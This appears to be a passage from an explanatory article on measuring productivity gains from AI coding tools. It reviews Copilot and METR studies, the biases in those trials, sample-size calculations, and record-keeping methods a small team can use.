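Heilman and colleagues then check whether something other than Copilot caused the increase. If a release had made the whole team busy, an engineer's use of Copilot should also predict her teammates' output, but their pull requests rose by only 1–2%. If the cause were general enthusiasm for AI, using Microsoft's AI features in Word or Excel should also predict pull requests, but it hardly did. Engineers also weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the gain was largest for pull requests that touched seven or more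 files, reaching 70% in the weeks of heaviest use.

The researchers acknowledge that these checks can't rule out weeks of easier work or unusual motivation. Their measure of use is also a problem, because the interactions it counts include suggestions that Copilot offers as people type. An engineer who spends 20 hours writing new code will see many suggestions and may open several pull requests. If she spends the same 20 hours in the same editor looking for one fault, she will see few suggestions and open at most one pull request. Some of the 41% may therefore reflect the kind of work rather than the tool. The randomised trials of autocomplete at three companies found a 26% gain, though the interval was wide enough to include 41%.

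A small team can also compare people with themselves and record their hours, but it won't have the Microsoft researchers' 413,732 weeks of records to average out the noise.

### METR's follow-up trial

A randomised trial solves the problem of busy weeks because chance decides which tasks get AI, but it only works if people accept the random assignment. METR started a second trial in August 2025 to find out how much newer tools had changed its earlier result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the method.

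The trial had 57 open-source developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. As before, each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI use.

The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. Largely because of what participants said, METR (2026) thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

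The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if the developer leaves out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose ten tasks would each take her two hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, so all ten take 15 hours instead of 20, a saving of 25%. If she leaves those three out of the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

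Other problems push the result in different directions:

| What happened | Likely effect on the measured saving |
|---|---|
| Developers who expected the most from AI stayed away | Too small |
| Developers held back tasks they wanted to do with AI | Too small |
| Some never finished tasks they had to do by hand | Too small, if those were the slowest tasks |
| Developers did other work while an agent ran | Too small if they counted that time, too large if they forgot minutes spent supervising |
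| Quality differed between work done with and without AI | Too small if AI users added more tests, too large if their code was worse |
| Developers chose tasks that suit AI | Too large for the work they used to do |

METR considers the refusals and the held-back tasks the most serious problems, so it treats its figures as a probable lower bound on the saving. But some people may have refused because METR had cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, and they weren't necessarily those with the most to gain from AI.

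*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analyses the data and estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits the idea that developers can partly tell which tasks will benefit, but the data are so noisy that the six-point gap could easily be chance.

Even a trial without these problems may not predict what another team will see. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates how much METR's first result might change in repeated trials if such results varied as much as those of trials in medicine and economics. The estimates range from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking almost three times as long. A team therefore has good reason to collect some evidence of its own.

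### Trials that nobody can refuse

METR's November 2026 pilot compared two Claude models on one fixed task, so participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't hold back a task.

An employer can go further and take AI away. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered an experiment with 6,806 employees of an IT services firm based in India, but the registration contains no results. Of these employees, 849 were randomly assigned to work without AI for a day, and the rest to use a weaker or stronger set of models. The firm had switched off everyone's usual AI tools without notice. Participants had 14 programming tasks and could not see the tests that scored them. Giving everyone the same tasks also prevents participants from choosing their own. However, the researchers removed tasks that the strongest model could solve at the first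 attempt, so the experiment leaves out some of the work that AI does best.

### A procedure for a team

The shop's team can't switch off AI for thousands of people, but it can avoid the worst of METR's difficulties by testing only the tasks on which colleagues disagree about using AI. It doesn't need a trial to decide whether an agent should delete unused code, and it shouldn't use random assignment to decide who handles the payments change. People will also accept random assignment more readily if they don't expect to lose much either way.

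1. **List the tasks first.** Each list covers the next two weeks and includes only work that the team will do whichever way the draw goes. Otherwise people will add tasks that they want only because AI makes them quick, and, as METR argues, the time saved on such tasks overstates their value.
2. **Record the judgements.** For each task, someone writes down the hours it would take by hand and rates its length, clarity, ease of checking, dependence on the surrounding system, error cost and upkeep as low, medium or high. This takes about two minutes. Nobody changes the ratings afterwards, because it is easy to remember a task that went badly as having been unclear from the start.
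3. **Draw lots for the disputed tasks.** The team still records the tasks it doesn't randomise, but keeps them out of the comparison.
4. **Keep every task in its group.** If she could have used AI on a task and chose not to, it still counts as an AI task. The team also reports how many tasks in each group nobody finished. If people abandon the hard tasks only when they have to work by hand, the remaining ones will make working by hand look quick.
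5. **Count everyone's attention.** The total includes writing the request, checking, repairs and colleagues' reviews. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, reviews took longer after agents arrived, so a record that stops when the pull request opens would miss part of the cost.
6. **Set a date to look again.** Three months after the merge is early enough for people to remember the change and late enough for some faults to appear.

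Agents that run in the background make it hard to say how long a task took. A programmer can divide her day into ten-minute blocks and assign each block to the task that got most of her attention. If she spends two blocks instructing an agent, four on a colleague's pull request and one checking the agent's result, the agent's task took 30 minutes of her time, although 70 minutes passed. She can record the elapsed time separately if someone was waiting for the result.

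Randomly assigning people instead of tasks to work with or without AI would stop anyone from holding back a task. But METR expects that even more people would refuse to take part, and the comparison would need more data because programmers differ so much.

### How many tasks a trial needs

Task times vary so much that a small trial can easily miss a real saving. The usual formula for the number of tasks in each group is:

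n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if AI made no difference, only one trial in 20 would show a difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the saving if it is real. Here s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of task time, and d is the saving on the same scale. Logarithms suit task times because a saving of one fifth then counts the same on a one-hour task as on a ten-hour one.

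Suppose s is 0.8, which means about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.45 and 2.2 times as long as the typical one. A 20% saving multiplies the time by 0.8, whose natural logarithm is −0.223, so d is 0.223. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 0.64 / 0.0498, or about 200 tasks per group and 400 in all.

If five programmers each finish four disputed tasks per week, 400 tasks will take them 20 weeks. At the recent pace, the length of tasks AI can complete would more than double in that time, so the trial would average results from tools of quite different ability.

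The forecasts from the second step of the procedure shorten the trial, because they explain some of the variation before it starts. If forecast and actual times have a correlation of 0.6, about what METR's developers achieved in the first trial, the team needs only 1 − 0.6² = 64% as many tasks. The size of the saving matters even more:

| True saving | Tasks per group | With forecasts |
|---|---|---|
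| 10% | about 900 | about 580 |
| 20% | about 200 | about 130 |
| 30% | about 80 | about 50 |
| 50% | about 21 | about 14 |

The draw can be uneven. If the team allows AI on two-thirds of the tasks, it needs about 450 tasks in all instead of 400, but people have to do only 150 by hand instead of 200. That may be worth it if it keeps a reluctant colleague in the trial.

A team will also want to know which kinds of task benefit. Detecting a difference of a given size between, say, clear and vague tasks takes about four times as many tasks as detecting an overall saving of that size. If the team compares all six properties anyway, one may well seem important by chance. Before the trial begins, the team should choose to compare only the property its members disagree about most.

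### What a small team can do instead

Two or three people will never collect 400 comparable tasks, but they can still detect a very large saving and learn a good deal from records that take a few minutes a day to keep.

The simplest method is to compare forecasts with results. Suppose the programmer forecasts every task and finds that those she does by hand take 1.3 times as long as she expected. She has also handed an agent 15 tasks that she forecast at 30 hours in total, so doing them by hand would probably have taken about 39. If they took 28 hours of the team's attention, the team saved about 11 hours, or 28%. This estimate assumes that her forecasts are equally wrong for both kinds of task. That assumption is somewhat safer if a colleague forecasts each task from its description, without knowing who or what will do it.

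The shop could also repeat old work. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long a fixed set of tasks would take by hand, then having engineers do them with the latest AI. It puts the cost of 50 one-hour tasks at roughly $10,000 per new model, and recommends swapping engineers. The shop could do this on a smaller scale with ten old issues whose hours somebody recorded at the time. For each one, the team restores the code to its state before the fix and has someone who didn't work on the issue redo it with an agent that can't access later versions. Ten issues are too few to detect a 20% saving, but they will show where the agent gets stuck, and the team can reuse them when a new model comes out.

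Agents also leave transcripts of their sessions, from which an AI model can estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) did this with 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, depending on the person. METR regards these figures as a loose upper limit. In 34 cases where it compared the model's estimates with people's, the model's typically differed by a factor of two or three and were usually higher. The transcripts also leave out everything people chose to do without the agent. They include work people would never have done by hand, which made up about 47% of the estimated hours in a small sample from one person.

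The person with the highest figure also ran the most agents at once, averaging at least 2.3. Running several agents may be a real advantage, which METR's trials would not capture because developers did one task at a time, or the extra agents may have been doing less valuable work. Transcripts are better for noticing changes from month to month than for measuring the saving.

If the team has time to keep only one record, it should count how often a result needs no repair. This estimates p directly and doesn't require anyone to imagine working without AI. If 30 of 40 results for one kind of task needed no repair, the true rate is probably between 60% and 86%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a cleanup from a change to familiar code, where p was 0.4 in the earlier example.

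### Looking again after some months

None of these records captures q or M on the day of the merge. At the three-month check, the programmer can go through the changes from the trial, including the ones people wrote by hand, and note which of them somebody had to fix or undo. She should also look at the next change to the same code and ask whoever made it how long the code took to understand. For an extra, such as a dashboard that nobody would have built by hand, she only needs to find out whether anyone still uses it.

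This check will miss most rare faults. Even if a hundred AI-assisted changes have caused no serious failures, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 3%, which would be far too high for the payments change. So a good record on help pages and invoices doesn't justify relaxing the approval rules for card payments.

The record can justify handing over a task or taking it back. If an agent's work repeatedly needed repairs on tasks she had rated as clear, her ratings are probably missing something, and the notes on those repairs are the best place to find out what. When a new model arrives, she can hand over a few of the tasks she used to keep, starting with those where a mistake would do little harm, to see whether her reasons for keeping them still hold.
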